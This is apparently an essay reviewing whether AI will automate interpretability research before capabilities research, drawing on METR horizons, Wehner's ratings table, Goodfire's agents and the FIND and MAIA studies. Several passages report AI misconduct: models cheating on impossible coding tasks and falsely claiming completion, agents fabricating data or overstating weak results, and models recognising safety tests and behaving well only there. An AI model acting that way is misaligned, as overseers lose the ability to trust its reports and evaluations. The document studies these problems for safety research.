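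Horizons on software tasks may not carry over to interpretability. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that the 16-hour figure covers only software development and requires success only half the time. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. A program can score every METR task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be, and few require efficient use of a scarce resource. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

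These objections apply fully to current interpretability research, where researchers choose the question and decide when an explanation is good enough. They apply less to Pfau's protocol, which would turn the invention of methods into a task that a program can score. A 50% success rate would also matter less under the protocol, because the reward would expose the failures. But someone would still have to design the tasks, set the value of computation and decide what the results mean for safety, and we can infer little from METR's horizons about how soon AI could do that. Pfau mentions another difficulty with converting the time researchers spend on a paper into a horizon. If they could have done parts of the work in parallel, only the longest unbroken part should count, which would make the forecast date earlier.

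A clear score does not guarantee fast progress. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six AI models tried to shorten the training time of a small language model, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, cut the time by about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The models started from code that volunteers had already made 33 times faster, so easy improvements were scarce. Interpretability probably has more of them left.

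### Pfau's later work

Other alignment work can also have a usable score. Anthropic reports that automated research closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap on ten alignment failures. Pfau's later work deals more with whether a good score means the model is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, classes white-box evidence as a proxy. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to measure something else and judge how relevant it is. The paper argues that human judgement is systematically unreliable on such questions, and that training agents to satisfy human reviewers concentrates the remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Pfau's 2025 reward avoids human approval as a target, but a method could legitimately earn it on every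 prediction task and still leave people mistaken about whether the model is safe.

In June 2026 Pfau helped found Resolution, a non-profit that brings together researchers from AISI and Timaeus. It plans to invest heavily in automated alignment research and to check results against mathematical theory as well as experiments, because a result that passes both is less likely to be false progress. Its founders write that they are not confident automation will work in time, even if the AIs involved are not scheming.

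## The case that capabilities research will be automated first

Pfau's protocol depends on a score that someone would first have to build, whereas capabilities researchers already have scores to work with. Bowkis and colleagues describe the usual routine in capabilities research as a tight loop of training a model, testing it on a benchmark, changing the training process and repeating. An agent can repeat this loop for as long as it has computing power, and developers can train agents on the benchmark scores. People who expect AI to automate capabilities research first usually begin with this advantage. They also argue that the work involves more engineering and fewer new ideas, that AI can learn from more papers and code, and that AI companies have a stronger financial reason to automate it.

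Simon Lermen's *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (2026) gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with tests that check whether a solution works. The best publicly reported model solved about 20% of them when the benchmark appeared in 2024, and by early 2026 several models solved more than 85%. In *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, a talk about the preprint, Lermen says that a model cannot fake solving a hard maths or programming problem. A model that recognises a safety test, however, can behave as the testers would like.

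This is slightly overstated, because models cheat on programming tests. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' results on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Capabilities researchers therefore have to guard against cheating too. But a program that passes its tests by cheating will usually fail when someone tries to use it, so people find the mistake quickly and with little effort.

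Agents also do well on alignment problems whose solutions can be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) warns that success in mitigating measurable failures may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that agents cannot yet do such research on their own. The case that capabilities research will be automated first therefore depends mainly on how much of that research produces results a program can check.

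### Ten research areas and seven factors

In January 2026 Jan Wehner, a governance researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy who used to work on interpretability, tried to quantify the comparison. His post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts the order in which ten research areas will reach a tenfold speed-up, but not the dates. He chose the tenfold threshold arbitrarily and thinks any factor between two and 30 would lead to roughly the same conclusions.

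He rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with a higher rating meaning that AI can speed up the area more easily. He based his ratings on skimming papers and reading AI-generated reports about each area's day-to-day work. For the data factor, he also checked the number of papers on Google Scholar, and for the insight factor, he had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate ten papers per area. He then asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to rate the areas and averaged their ratings with his, giving his own five-eighths of the weight.

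The table compares interpretability with the average of the five capabilities areas. These averages, and the last column, follow from Wehner's ratings and weights.

| Factor | What earns a high rating | Weight | Interpretability | Capabilities average | Effect on interpretability's relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | Short tasks | 1.0 | 7.62 | 5.57 | +0.24 |
| Insight or engineering | Mostly routine engineering | 1.5 | 4.56 | 7.09 | −0.44 |
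| Data | Many papers and much open code | 0.2 | 4.88 | 6.80 | −0.04 |
| Feedback quality | Clear criteria for success | 2.5 | 3.88 | 7.50 | −1.05 |
| Compute or labour | Extra labour helps even without extra compute | 2.5 | 7.88 | 4.45 | +1.00 |
| Scheming risk | Scheming AI would do little harm to the work | 0.4 | 2.00 | 8.60 | −0.31 |
| Commercial incentive | AI companies want to automate the work | 0.5 | 3.88 | 9.13 | −0.31 |

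An area's score is its weighted average. The weights add up to 8.6, so for interpretability the calculation is

(1.0 × 7.62 + 1.5 × 4.56 + 0.2 × 4.88 + 2.5 × 3.88 + 2.5 × 7.88 + 0.4 × 2.00 + 0.5 × 3.88) / 8.6 = 47.58 / 8.6 = 5.53.

This puts it seventh of the ten areas:

1. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in many steps: 7.35
2. Training and inference efficiency, or getting the same ability from less computation: 7.09
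3. Generating and selecting training data: 6.22
4. Post-training methods, which refine a model after its main training: 6.21
5. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities: 5.93
6. AI control, which tries to get useful work safely out of AI that may be misaligned: 5.78
7. Interpretability: 5.53
8. Algorithmic improvements to pre-training, a model's main training on large amounts of text: 5.37
9. Scalable oversight, or ways to supervise AI on work that people cannot easily check: 4.76
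10. Alignment theory: 4.04

The capabilities areas average 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21. Pre-training is the only capabilities area that ranks below interpretability, because progress there depends heavily on hardware. Wehner gives pre-training only 2.12 for compute.

Clear feedback is the largest advantage the table gives capabilities research. It counts for more than twice as much as engineering, and for more than all the remaining advantages combined. The larger supply of papers and code adds little, because Wehner gives it a weight of only 0.2.

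### How far better scoring would move interpretability

Interpretability's advantage on compute almost exactly cancels its disadvantage on feedback. If its feedback rating rose from 3.88 to 7.5, the figure for pre-training, its score would become

(47.58 + 2.5 × 3.62) / 8.6 = 6.58.

That would put interpretability third, behind agent scaffolding and training efficiency and above the capabilities average. Even a feedback rating of about 6.3 would be enough for third place. Most of the disagreement between Wehner and the people who expect early automation of interpretability is therefore about whether a machine can check an explanation. Pfau's protocol is meant to make this possible. Wehner, too, recommends turning more safety problems into what he calls "numbers-go-up" science.

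Even if better scoring raised interpretability's feedback rating to 10, its overall score would be 7.31, still just behind agent scaffolding. The remaining gap comes mainly from its greater need for insight, its exposure to scheming AI and its weaker commercial backing. The compute rating matters nearly as much as the feedback rating. With the capabilities average of 4.45 for compute, interpretability would score 4.54 and fall to ninth, so the case for it also depends on its experiments continuing to need little compute.

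Feedback also varies widely within interpretability, which a single rating doesn't show. Wehner's emphasis on feedback draws on Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, which distinguishes three kinds of research. The easiest to automate is research that aims to improve a number. "Normal science" gets its feedback from experiments, and conceptual research depends on people thinking a question through. Interpretability includes all three. Comparing two sparse autoencoders on a benchmark belongs to the first kind, tracing the IOI circuit to the second, and deciding what should count as a feature largely to the third. A researcher could reasonably rate the benchmark work 7.5 and the conceptual work close to the 1.38 that Wehner gives alignment theory. Wehner acknowledges that some problems within an area will be easier to automate than others.

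He spent about a week on the forecast, is unsure of both the ratings and the weights, and says readers should not rely heavily on its conclusions. His weights are fairly favorable to interpretability. If all seven factors counted equally, interpretability would score 4.96 and every capabilities area would rank above every safety area. Better AI might also speed up all ten areas at almost the same time, in which case the order would matter little.

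The model also leaves out some reasons to expect early automation of interpretability. Wehner did not count how easily researchers can divide the work among many agents, how often people hold up the process, or whether researchers would move between areas. In the comments, Ben West suggested adding a factor for work in which quantity matters more than quality. Control researchers, for example, can use large numbers of mediocre examples of an AI inserting a back door. Wehner liked the idea but said it did not affect his conclusions. Feature labelling would probably score well on this factor, since a few bad labels among millions do limited harm. Even so, a rating of 10 on an extra factor with a weight of 1.0 would raise interpretability's score only to 6.0, and the capabilities areas would get a rating on it too.

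Another commenter pointed out that all five capabilities areas are based on today's approach to language models. None covers the kind of discovery that produced the transformer, the network design these models use. Wehner agreed that his forecast would be much less relevant if more general AI came from a different approach. Capabilities researchers would then need more insight and might have fewer benchmarks to guide them, so they would lose part of their advantage.

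### Measuring more capable systems

Rohin Shah, a research scientist on Google DeepMind's technical AGI safety team, disagreed with Wehner's conclusion. He thought the forecast relied too much on scheming. Because nobody knows whether AI systems of roughly human level will scheme, he saw two main possibilities: either alignment keeps up with capabilities, or capabilities research speeds up first. Wehner replied that he had already halved the weight on scheming because of this uncertainty, and that removing the factor entirely would not change his conclusion. Without it, interpretability still scores lower than the capabilities areas, at 5.70 compared with an average of 6.34. Wehner said feedback was the factor that moved him most.

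Shah's other objection is harder to answer. Capabilities researchers need to know whether a change has made a model more capable. When models work on tasks that take minutes or hours, researchers can test this quickly. If a model can do most tasks that take a week, the obvious test is to give it difficult tasks and see how well it does, but this takes a very long time to produce a useful result. Researchers then have to speed up the test or find a faster substitute. METR's difficulty in putting an upper limit on Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon suggests that the problem has already begun.

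Shah made two exceptions, for efficiency research and pre-training. Efficiency research lowers a model's cost while holding its ability constant, so it doesn't require measuring a new level of ability. Pre-training has a good proxy in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts new text. Another participant in the discussion thought that pre-training alone could take AI to tasks of one to three months, but that training text would begin to run out in the early 2030s, and perplexity would then become a worse general guide.

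Safety research, by contrast, can often continue with short tasks. Nobody can safely test whether a powerful AI would take over, so safety researchers already rely on substitute tests, many of which are short. Much interpretability work can also use short tasks. For example, patching an attention head takes one run of the model on each input, whether the model can work for an hour or a month.

Wehner had rated task length as neutral between safety and capabilities. He told Shah he was happy to defer to him on this, and asked whether the point applied to every area of capabilities research. After hearing Shah's explanation, Wehner concluded that Shah's objection belonged under feedback quality, not task length.

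Shah's argument would narrow the gap between interpretability and capabilities research but not close it, at least on Wehner's weights. Suppose the feedback ratings of agent scaffolding, data generation and post-training, the areas without an exception, all fell to interpretability's 3.88. Agent scaffolding would then score 6.30, data generation 5.60 and post-training 5.19. Interpretability would overtake post-training but remain behind the other two and behind training efficiency, which would keep its 7.09.

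Capabilities researchers can also fall back on cruder measures. In another forum discussion, a commenter pointed out that AI's revenue, or eventually the world's output of chips and electricity, can show whether capabilities are advancing. Alignment has no similar measure, and its final judge is a person who may be mistaken. Carlsmith takes some comfort that evaluation problems can slow the automation of capabilities research too. He expects people to work hard on solving them if they hold back valuable work elsewhere in the economy. But the solutions could arrive too late, after AI has begun to improve very quickly, and mistakes in other fields may be less dangerous than mistakes in alignment.

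### How much of the argument applies to interpretability

Lermen's preprint compares capabilities research with alignment as a whole, in which he includes interpretability. He had already argued in *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* that AI is unlikely to speed up alignment before capabilities. The preprint gives several reasons for this view, some of which apply less to interpretability than to the rest of alignment.

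The first difficulty is the lack of metrics, which Pfau also saw in work on corrigibility and power-seeking. Lermen calls interpretability a partial exception, because SAEBench evaluates methods for training sparse autoencoders on a small language model. This gives agents a score to improve, but a better autoencoder is only one step towards explaining what a model does.

Lermen's next reason is that capable models can often recognise tests. An agent that optimises a model for good behaviour in tests may therefore produce one that behaves well only in tests. This is a serious problem for behavioural research, but interpretability can help. In automated tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in about 1% of transcripts, while probes of its activations detected signs of this awareness in 29%. When Anthropic suppressed the relevant representation, which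 requires white-box access, misaligned behaviour increased modestly.

He also points to conceptual questions that capabilities researchers do not face, such as what it means for a system to be aligned or what it should do when the people instructing it disagree. Interpretability researchers can postpone most of these questions. For example, they can study how GPT-2 Small predicts the right name without deciding how a good AI should behave. But they face conceptual questions of their own, and Wehner's low rating for insight reflects this.

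Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes through later work, as researchers in most sciences do. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, thought light travelled through a medium called the aether, an idea physicists gave up after experiments and then Einstein's theory. In alignment, one overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Interpretability falls somewhere in between. Later researchers filled gaps and found faults in the IOI explanation, and nobody came to harm in the meantime. Such errors become dangerous when a company relies on an explanation to decide whether a powerful model is safe.

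Capabilities research also has the advantage that it improves the AI that carries it out. Lermen represents an AI's research ability as C and assumes that it grows in proportion to its current level:

dC/dt = kC

When AI agents do capabilities research, they help build more capable agents. If their research ability C follows dC/dt = kC, it grows exponentially, provided that hardware, data and the supply of ideas do not hold it back. Interpretability research does much less to make the next agent more capable, but it can use the better agents. If its progress P follows dP/dt = mC, then dP/dC = m/k, which is constant. Equal gains in research ability then come with equal amounts of interpretability progress, however fast the whole process runs, so in this simple model self-improvement alone does not make interpretability fall further behind. The amount of progress that comes with each gain depends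 on m/k, which is how useful the agents are for interpretability compared with capabilities research. That depends partly on how well each field can score the agents' work.

### The distribution of computing power

After Lermen's talk, an audience member suggested that alignment might gain more from AI because it has so few researchers. Others have drawn the opposite conclusion, arguing that if AI multiplies what each researcher can do, capabilities research will keep its lead because it has more researchers.

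Which of them is right depends on how AI labour is divided between the fields. Suppose capabilities research has 1,000 people and interpretability has 100. If AI triples everyone's output, capabilities research remains ten times as large. If each field instead receives agents equal to 1,000 more researchers, capabilities research doubles while interpretability grows elevenfold. Lermen expects companies to put most of their computing power into capabilities, because it is more profitable and because a company that reserved half for safety would probably fall behind its competitors. Another member of the audience doubted that the companies pushing hardest on capabilities were winning, and Lermen agreed that the situation was messy.

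Wehner gives this incentive a weight of only 0.5. If it had the same weight as feedback, 2.5, the gap between interpretability and the capabilities average would grow from 0.9 to 1.7 points, and pre-training would overtake interpretability. Companies could change this factor without any scientific advance. Wehner suggests that they commit a fixed share of computing power to automated safety research, or use each new model for a month of safety work before applying it to capabilities.

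## The case that only the routine part of interpretability will be automated early

Wehner gave interpretability a single rating on each factor, but the field's work varies widely. Some researchers expect AI to take over the repetitive part soon and the rest much later. On this view, when AI automates interpretability depends on how much of the work is repetitive and how much the rest slows the field.

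### From small variations to new paradigms

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn sorts interpretability projects into three levels of difficulty for AI. The easiest projects vary one detail of an existing method, such as training sparse autoencoders with several alternatives to the ReLU function to see which works best. The main requirement is time to run the experiments, and Hobbhahn thought in 2025 that AI could soon handle many such projects. One commenter was already mentoring a project that tried out autoencoder variants and ran SAEBench on them automatically.

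Small improvements to a method come next. Hobbhahn's example is inventing a new way to label features and designing a fair, rigorous comparison with the old one. He suggests that researchers prepare by writing up well-defined proposals that agents can carry out once they are good enough.

New paradigms are the hardest part of interpretability to automate. Hobbhahn mentions APD, a method that breaks down a network's weights into components, whereas sparse autoencoders work on its activations. He expects work like this to be significantly harder to automate than the median capabilities project, because the goal is vague and the work needs both theoretical insight and skilled execution. It is also unclear how to evaluate an entirely new approach, and his understanding is that people had struggled with that question for about five years.

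His comparison is uneven because it sets the hardest interpretability projects against a typical capabilities project. Capabilities researchers sometimes need new paradigms too, such as the transformer. Interpretability as a whole ranks behind capabilities research only if it depends more on new paradigms than capabilities research does. That may well be true, because Sharkey and colleagues think current methods would not give satisfactory explanations even if AI ran them from end to end.

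The routine part of interpretability may also grow each time someone solves one of the harder problems. Hobbhahn sees a pattern in which researchers solve a hard conceptual question and then quickly automate the resulting procedure, as happened with circuit tracing and ACDC. He thinks checks on the quality of features can be automated too. Researchers look at a handful of criteria, such as how often a feature fires on text that doesn't fit its label, and a language model could apply each of them with a little prompting. He calls this a limited outside view.

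### How people can judge the work

Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people can judge the result, not by how difficult the thinking is. Relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check it with mathematics and experiments. The table applies his three kinds to interpretability.

| Class | How people judge the result | Interpretability work in this class |
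|---|---|---|
| A number to improve | A program computes a score | Lowering an autoencoder's reconstruction error; finding the smallest circuit that keeps 90% of a behaviour |
| Normal science | Experiments test what an explanation predicts | Working out what an attention head does; finding out why a knockout had little effect |
| Conceptual research | People think about it and argue | Deciding what counts as an explanation; judging whether a set of findings shows that a model is safe |

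Carlsmith himself places one circuit study, a 2025 analysis by Lindsey and colleagues, in normal science. In one of its cases, a model worked backwards to decide which false answer to give. The team intervened on the features involved to test whether they had the effects described in their explanation. The other placements follow from his definitions.

He is fairly optimistic about automating normal science. Biologists and physicists have a good record of recognising sound work even without a single metric to score it by, and people who experiment on AI models have better access to what they study and get results faster. Conceptual research has a much weaker record, as the long-running disagreements in philosophy show.

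The same work can fall into different categories under the two schemes. A method like APD is a new paradigm in Hobbhahn's ranking, but it is normal science under Carlsmith's scheme if experiments can show that it explains networks better than its rivals. Inventing such a method might still take rare insight. But if the main obstacle is that nobody knows how to compare these methods, a good test would make the work much easier to automate. Pfau's reward is an attempt to build such a test.

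### The routine share of a project

Much of an interpretability project is ordinary programming. Researchers prepare input data and write hooks (code that reads or overwrites activations while the model runs). They train sparse autoencoders, run sweeps (the same experiment with many settings), plot the results and debug the code. In the IOI project, this work included filling the sentence templates and patching the heads one at a time. Wang and colleagues also had to choose a behaviour worth studying, notice that knocking out the Name Movers had surprisingly little effect, guess why, and decide when their explanation was good enough.

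Nobody seems to have published a measured breakdown of how interpretability researchers spend their time. The closest evidence comes from *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), for which Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI, with specialities that included interpretability. All eight said that engineering and debugging can take a lot of time. Six stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are extremely important, though from their descriptions these seemed to take little time. All eight thought that any automation over the next five years would centre on work such as coding and debugging rather than creating hypotheses or analysing results. Only two expected AI to take over many tasks completely, while the other six mostly expected better assistants.

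The eight participants also disagreed when Owen asked what difference it would make if an agent could carry out well-defined experiments by itself. One said that it would automate 60% of their time, and another that it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Five were closer to the first view and three to the second. Part of the disagreement probably comes from their different jobs. The first participant had spent at least a month implementing variants of attention from published papers. The second thought that in original work, writing the code yourself is part of the research, because you notice each decision and can retrace your decisions when something goes wrong.

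Debugging is also only partly routine. One participant estimated that it takes about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails to work. Some bugs produce an error message, and an agent can keep trying fixes until the message disappears. Others only produce wrong results, which are harder to notice. In interpretability, a hook attached to the wrong layer could produce a plausible graph, and a researcher would have to know what to expect to suspect a mistake.

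These estimates are more than two years old, and Owen calls them approximate and speculative. He suggests recording researchers' screens to get better estimates. The descriptions of the work are probably more reliable today than the forecasts about AI, since the participants knew their own jobs well.

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* covers interpretability more directly, drawing on several months of using agents at the company, which specialises in the field. Its agent, Scribe, runs experiments in a notebook, a document that mixes code with results and keeps the model loaded in memory, so the agent can fix and rerun a failed step without reloading everything. In one test, the researchers gave Scribe the genomics model Evo 2, a sparse autoencoder and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. It found one that responds to the genes for ribosomal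 RNA, a feature Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported in a preprint. In another test, it found a direction in an image model's weights that could be used to reduce unwanted memorisation, which the researchers found surprisingly useful.

The first test shows that an agent can search well with very little guidance. It gives less evidence about whether an agent can tell that a discovery matters, because people had already decided that this one mattered.

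Goodfire's main complaint is that agents have poor judgement. An agent writing software can keep working until its tests pass, but an experiment has no equivalent signal that it is finished or correct. Scribe and similar agents tended to be too optimistic. Some made up data when a bug stopped them from getting real data. Some described weak results as meaningful, or drew attention to the one input in a hundred that worked. Others reported 100% accuracy without suspecting a mistake. Agents also lack much of what a team knows, such as which ideas failed months ago or what somebody concluded in a chat thread.

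The company was using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and expected many of these habits to disappear as models improved. More recent work suggests some of the difficulty remains. Tan and colleagues found in 2026 that agents often misinterpret their own measurements. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents did all the engineering but reached conclusions that the original researchers rejected.

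Agents can still do some of the work outside engineering. Goodfire found that models propose surprisingly good follow-up experiments once a first experiment has worked. Their broad knowledge can also help them recognise patterns that might mean nothing to a machine-learning specialist. For example, Evo 2 behaves differently when it reads the DNA sequences TAA, TAG and TGA, which an agent immediately identifies as the stop codons that mark where a protein ends.

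Some reports also suggest that junior researchers already work faster with AI, but the evidence is weak. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog wrote that Neel Nanda thinks his interpretability fellows at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, are going "way faster" thanks to AI. This claim is second-hand and includes no figure. Junior researchers may gain more than the field as a whole, because Owen's more senior participants spent less of their time on engineering. Factors other than AI also speed fellows up. *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, written by a fellow, reports much faster progress from running sweeps on 32 graphics processors for half an hour instead of on two for eight hours, which uses the same total computing time.

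### What the share means for speed

The forecast depends heavily on which of Owen's participants are right. The table shows the overall speed-up, 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*), for several values of *p*, the share of the work that AI makes *k* times faster. A share of 5% is about three working days in a three-month project.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI does it 5 times faster | AI does it 20 times faster | AI does it instantly |
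|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 60% | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 10.3 | 20 |

AI that does all well-defined experiments instantly would more than double the pace of research if those experiments take up 60% of research time, but would hardly change it if they take up only a small share.

A tenfold speed-up with *k* = 20 requires (1 − *p*) + *p*/20 = 0.1, so *p* ≈ 0.95. In the earlier example of a 100-hour project with 80 routine hours, AI would also have to speed up about 15 of the 20 hours that people spend choosing questions and judging results. An AI that only did engineering could not produce a tenfold speed-up unless engineering took up at least 90% of the work, however fast the AI was.

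The formula also leaves out the work that agents create. Goodfire reports that its researchers now spend more time planning, writing down decisions, supervising agents and reviewing their output, and that human checking is the main limit on running more experiments. If the 100-hour project needs 10 extra hours of review, it takes 20 + 4 + 10 = 34 hours, and the speed-up falls from 4.2 to 2.9. A researcher can run several projects at once to avoid waiting for agents, but each still takes 30 hours of human attention, so they can complete about three projects in the time one used to take.

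The same limits apply to capabilities research. Carlsmith thinks parts of it resemble normal science and also need creativity, good taste in choosing experiments and careful interpretation. The race between the fields therefore depends on which has the larger share of routine work, and even a small difference could be important. If AI did all routine work instantly, a field that was 90% routine would move ten times as fast, and one that was 80% routine would move five times as fast.

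### Trying more ideas

Good judgement is less valuable when trying an idea takes very few resources. Suppose that one in five of an experienced researcher's ideas works, compared with one in 50 of an agent's. A researcher who tries five ideas has a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). The agent needs 55 attempts for the same chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁵ ≈ 0.67). If those attempts require few resources, the agent can match the researcher despite much worse judgement.

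Anthropic has tried something like this with alignment research. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes the set-up behind the weak-to-strong results of Wen and colleagues. Several copies of Claude proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum, and a server scored each idea. The researchers gave each copy a slightly different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Otherwise the copies might have pursued nearly identical ideas, whereas the calculation above assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also relied on scores in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents proposed training methods and data, and public benchmarks measured whether problems such as deception and sycophancy became less common.

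Both projects had a number to improve. Without a reliable one, extra attempts can produce mostly false successes. Suppose a test passes every good idea and 5% of the bad ones. The researcher's five ideas will produce on average one real success and 0.2 false ones, so about 83% of the apparent successes are real. The agent's 55 ideas will produce 1.1 real successes and 2.7 false ones, so only 29% are real. Somebody then has to tell them apart, which takes the judgement that seemed unnecessary at the start of the project. Goodfire's over-optimistic agents would report even more false successes.

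Hobbhahn expects the same difficulty on a larger scale. Researchers may have to choose among thousands of proposals with little time to understand each one, and the AIs that wrote them might be trying to game the selection. He therefore wants people to work on better metrics now. He also expects ideas to become more important as execution gets easier, and thinks some researchers should spend a meaningful part of their time writing proposals for agents instead of carrying out projects themselves.

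Interpretability does have one advantage over software development. If several agents write the same feature of an app, most of the effort is wasted and they may break each other's code. Agents that study the same open question usually try different approaches, and if they reach the same conclusion, their agreement counts as a replication. Goodfire adds that an unreviewed experiment does little harm because researchers can carry on with related questions, whereas unreviewed code can leave a team with a program it no longer understands. This holds as long as nobody builds on the unreviewed results.

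Making more attempts helps least with conceptual questions. If an AI proposes a hundred definitions of a feature, people still have to debate which one to use. To choose well itself, the AI would need better judgement, which researchers have begun to measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) introduces a benchmark of 92 comparisons in which a model has to identify the research proposal that experienced AI safety researchers prefer. A good score would show that a model agrees with experts about which proposals look promising, but not that those proposals lead to good research, which takes much longer to find out.

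Carlsmith thinks the conceptual part may also be within reach. In his 2025 essay he already found the best models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and he points out that conceptual work never has to wait for an experiment. He is also cautiously optimistic that people can build AI that does alignment research as well as top human experts without major untestable conceptual advances. He thinks this mainly requires much more of the empirical work that researchers already do. If so, automating only the empirical part of interpretability would still be a large gain.

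Automating the routine part might even help to automate the rest. Huge amounts of automated interpretability research could give people better evidence about whether an AI is honestly trying to do good work, so they could rely on it more in areas where they cannot check the results directly. Carlsmith is unsure how much this would help, but thinks it could plausibly be quite a lot. However, an honest AI could still misunderstand what an explanation should be, and checking its motives would not reveal the mistake. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post feared that empirical work could get too far ahead of theory, and that AI might then begin to improve itself before anyone had a framework that would hold for much more capable systems. The commenter thought automated interpretability was especially likely to lead to this.

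## What full access to a model's internals gives an automated researcher

Full access to the network is the least disputed of the five premises behind the case for early automation. It is less clear how much an AI researcher gains from that access, and several recent experiments have tried to measure this.

### The comparison with biology

A neuroscientist can usually record only a small sample of an animal's neurons. The animal moves, tires and learns between trials, so no trial exactly repeats an earlier one. Removing part of the brain is usually irreversible, and there is no second copy of the animal to compare with the first.

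A researcher studying GPT-2 Small can use a program to save every activation in the residual stream after each of the model's 12 layers. For a 15-token sentence, that is 768 × 15 × 12 = 138,240 activations. Running the sentence again gives the same numbers, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. The researcher can also overwrite one activation, observe the effect and undo the change, or make a thousand copies of the model and run a different experiment on each.

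A researcher can repeat experiments on identical copies of a model without white-box access. An agent that can only send prompts can still run the same test thousands of times, so it already has much of the advantage that studying models has over studying biology.

Developers can also copy an automated researcher. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people who search a model for a planted flaw cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. With agents, developers can start any number from the same state, give a tool to only some of them, and compare the results to see how much the tool contributes.

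### FIND and MAIA

Two projects led by MIT researchers gave early evidence on whether language models can plan such experiments. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions with known answers. One function gives the capital of any country except those in South America, for which it returns "undefined". Others do arithmetic, edit text or imitate a neuron that responds to a concept such as plants. An agent chose inputs, looked at the outputs, revised its hypothesis and then described the function in words or code.

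In FIND, the best agent failed to adequately describe 48% of the functions. Its descriptions often captured a function's general behaviour but missed local details, such as an exception for one continent. The agent could see only inputs and outputs, so FIND tested how well it could experiment without white-box access.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) added some access to internals. Its agent, MAIA, used GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, to study individual units in vision models. MAIA wrote short programs that could find the 15 images that activated a unit most strongly, generate or edit images, and measure the unit's activation on each image. To check whether a unit responded to bow ties in general, MAIA could generate images of a pet and a child wearing one, then replace the bow tie with a plain shirt.

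MAIA described 100 units in each of three vision models. The team scored each description by having GPT-4 use it to propose images that should or should not activate the unit, then measuring the activations. MAIA's descriptions predicted the activations better than descriptions from an earlier system that did no experiments, and often about as well as descriptions by human experts with the same tools. On artificial units with known answers, human judges preferred MAIA's description to an expert's in 53% of comparisons.

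The team also gave MAIA a dog-breed classifier trained on images that nearly always showed each breed against the same kind of background. MAIA examined 50 neurons and picked 22 that seemed to respond to the dog regardless of background. A new classifier built on those 22 was right 83.7% of the time when the backgrounds changed, compared with 77.9% for one built on all 50 and 73.1% for the original model.

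MAIA read the network's activations but changed only the images, so it made less use of its access than Wang and colleagues did when they studied GPT-2 Small by hand. It also needed people to catch its confirmation bias and the conclusions it drew from too few examples. The models behind it are long out of date, but researchers still use the design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's tools for a newer agent, and *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label visual concepts, with a prompt to conclude after 25 rounds.

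### Choosing the units

Full access gives a researcher every number in a network, but it does not show which combinations belong together. Neurons and attention heads are easy to list, but many have several unrelated roles. People had already chosen the units that MAIA described.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are almost perpendicular. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036, so a feature active with a strength of 1 changes the reading for another feature by about 0.036. When 20 other features are active, their effects partly cancel and the typical error is √20 × 0.036 ≈ 0.16, which is small enough to tell an active feature from an inactive one. With 500 active features, the error would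 be about 0.8 and the readings would be nearly useless. Superposition works well only when few features are active at once, which is why sparse autoencoders look for descriptions with few active features.

The activations alone do not determine what the features are. Describing 768 activations with 24,576 features is like solving 768 equations with 24,576 unknowns, which normally have infinitely many solutions. The penalty on feature strengths favours one solution, but a different penalty or a longer list of features can favour another. One autoencoder might have a single feature for dogs while a larger one has a feature for each breed, and both might reconstruct the activations well. Other methods, such as APD, divide up the weights instead of the activations. Even when researchers agree on the units, several explanations may fit the same internals.

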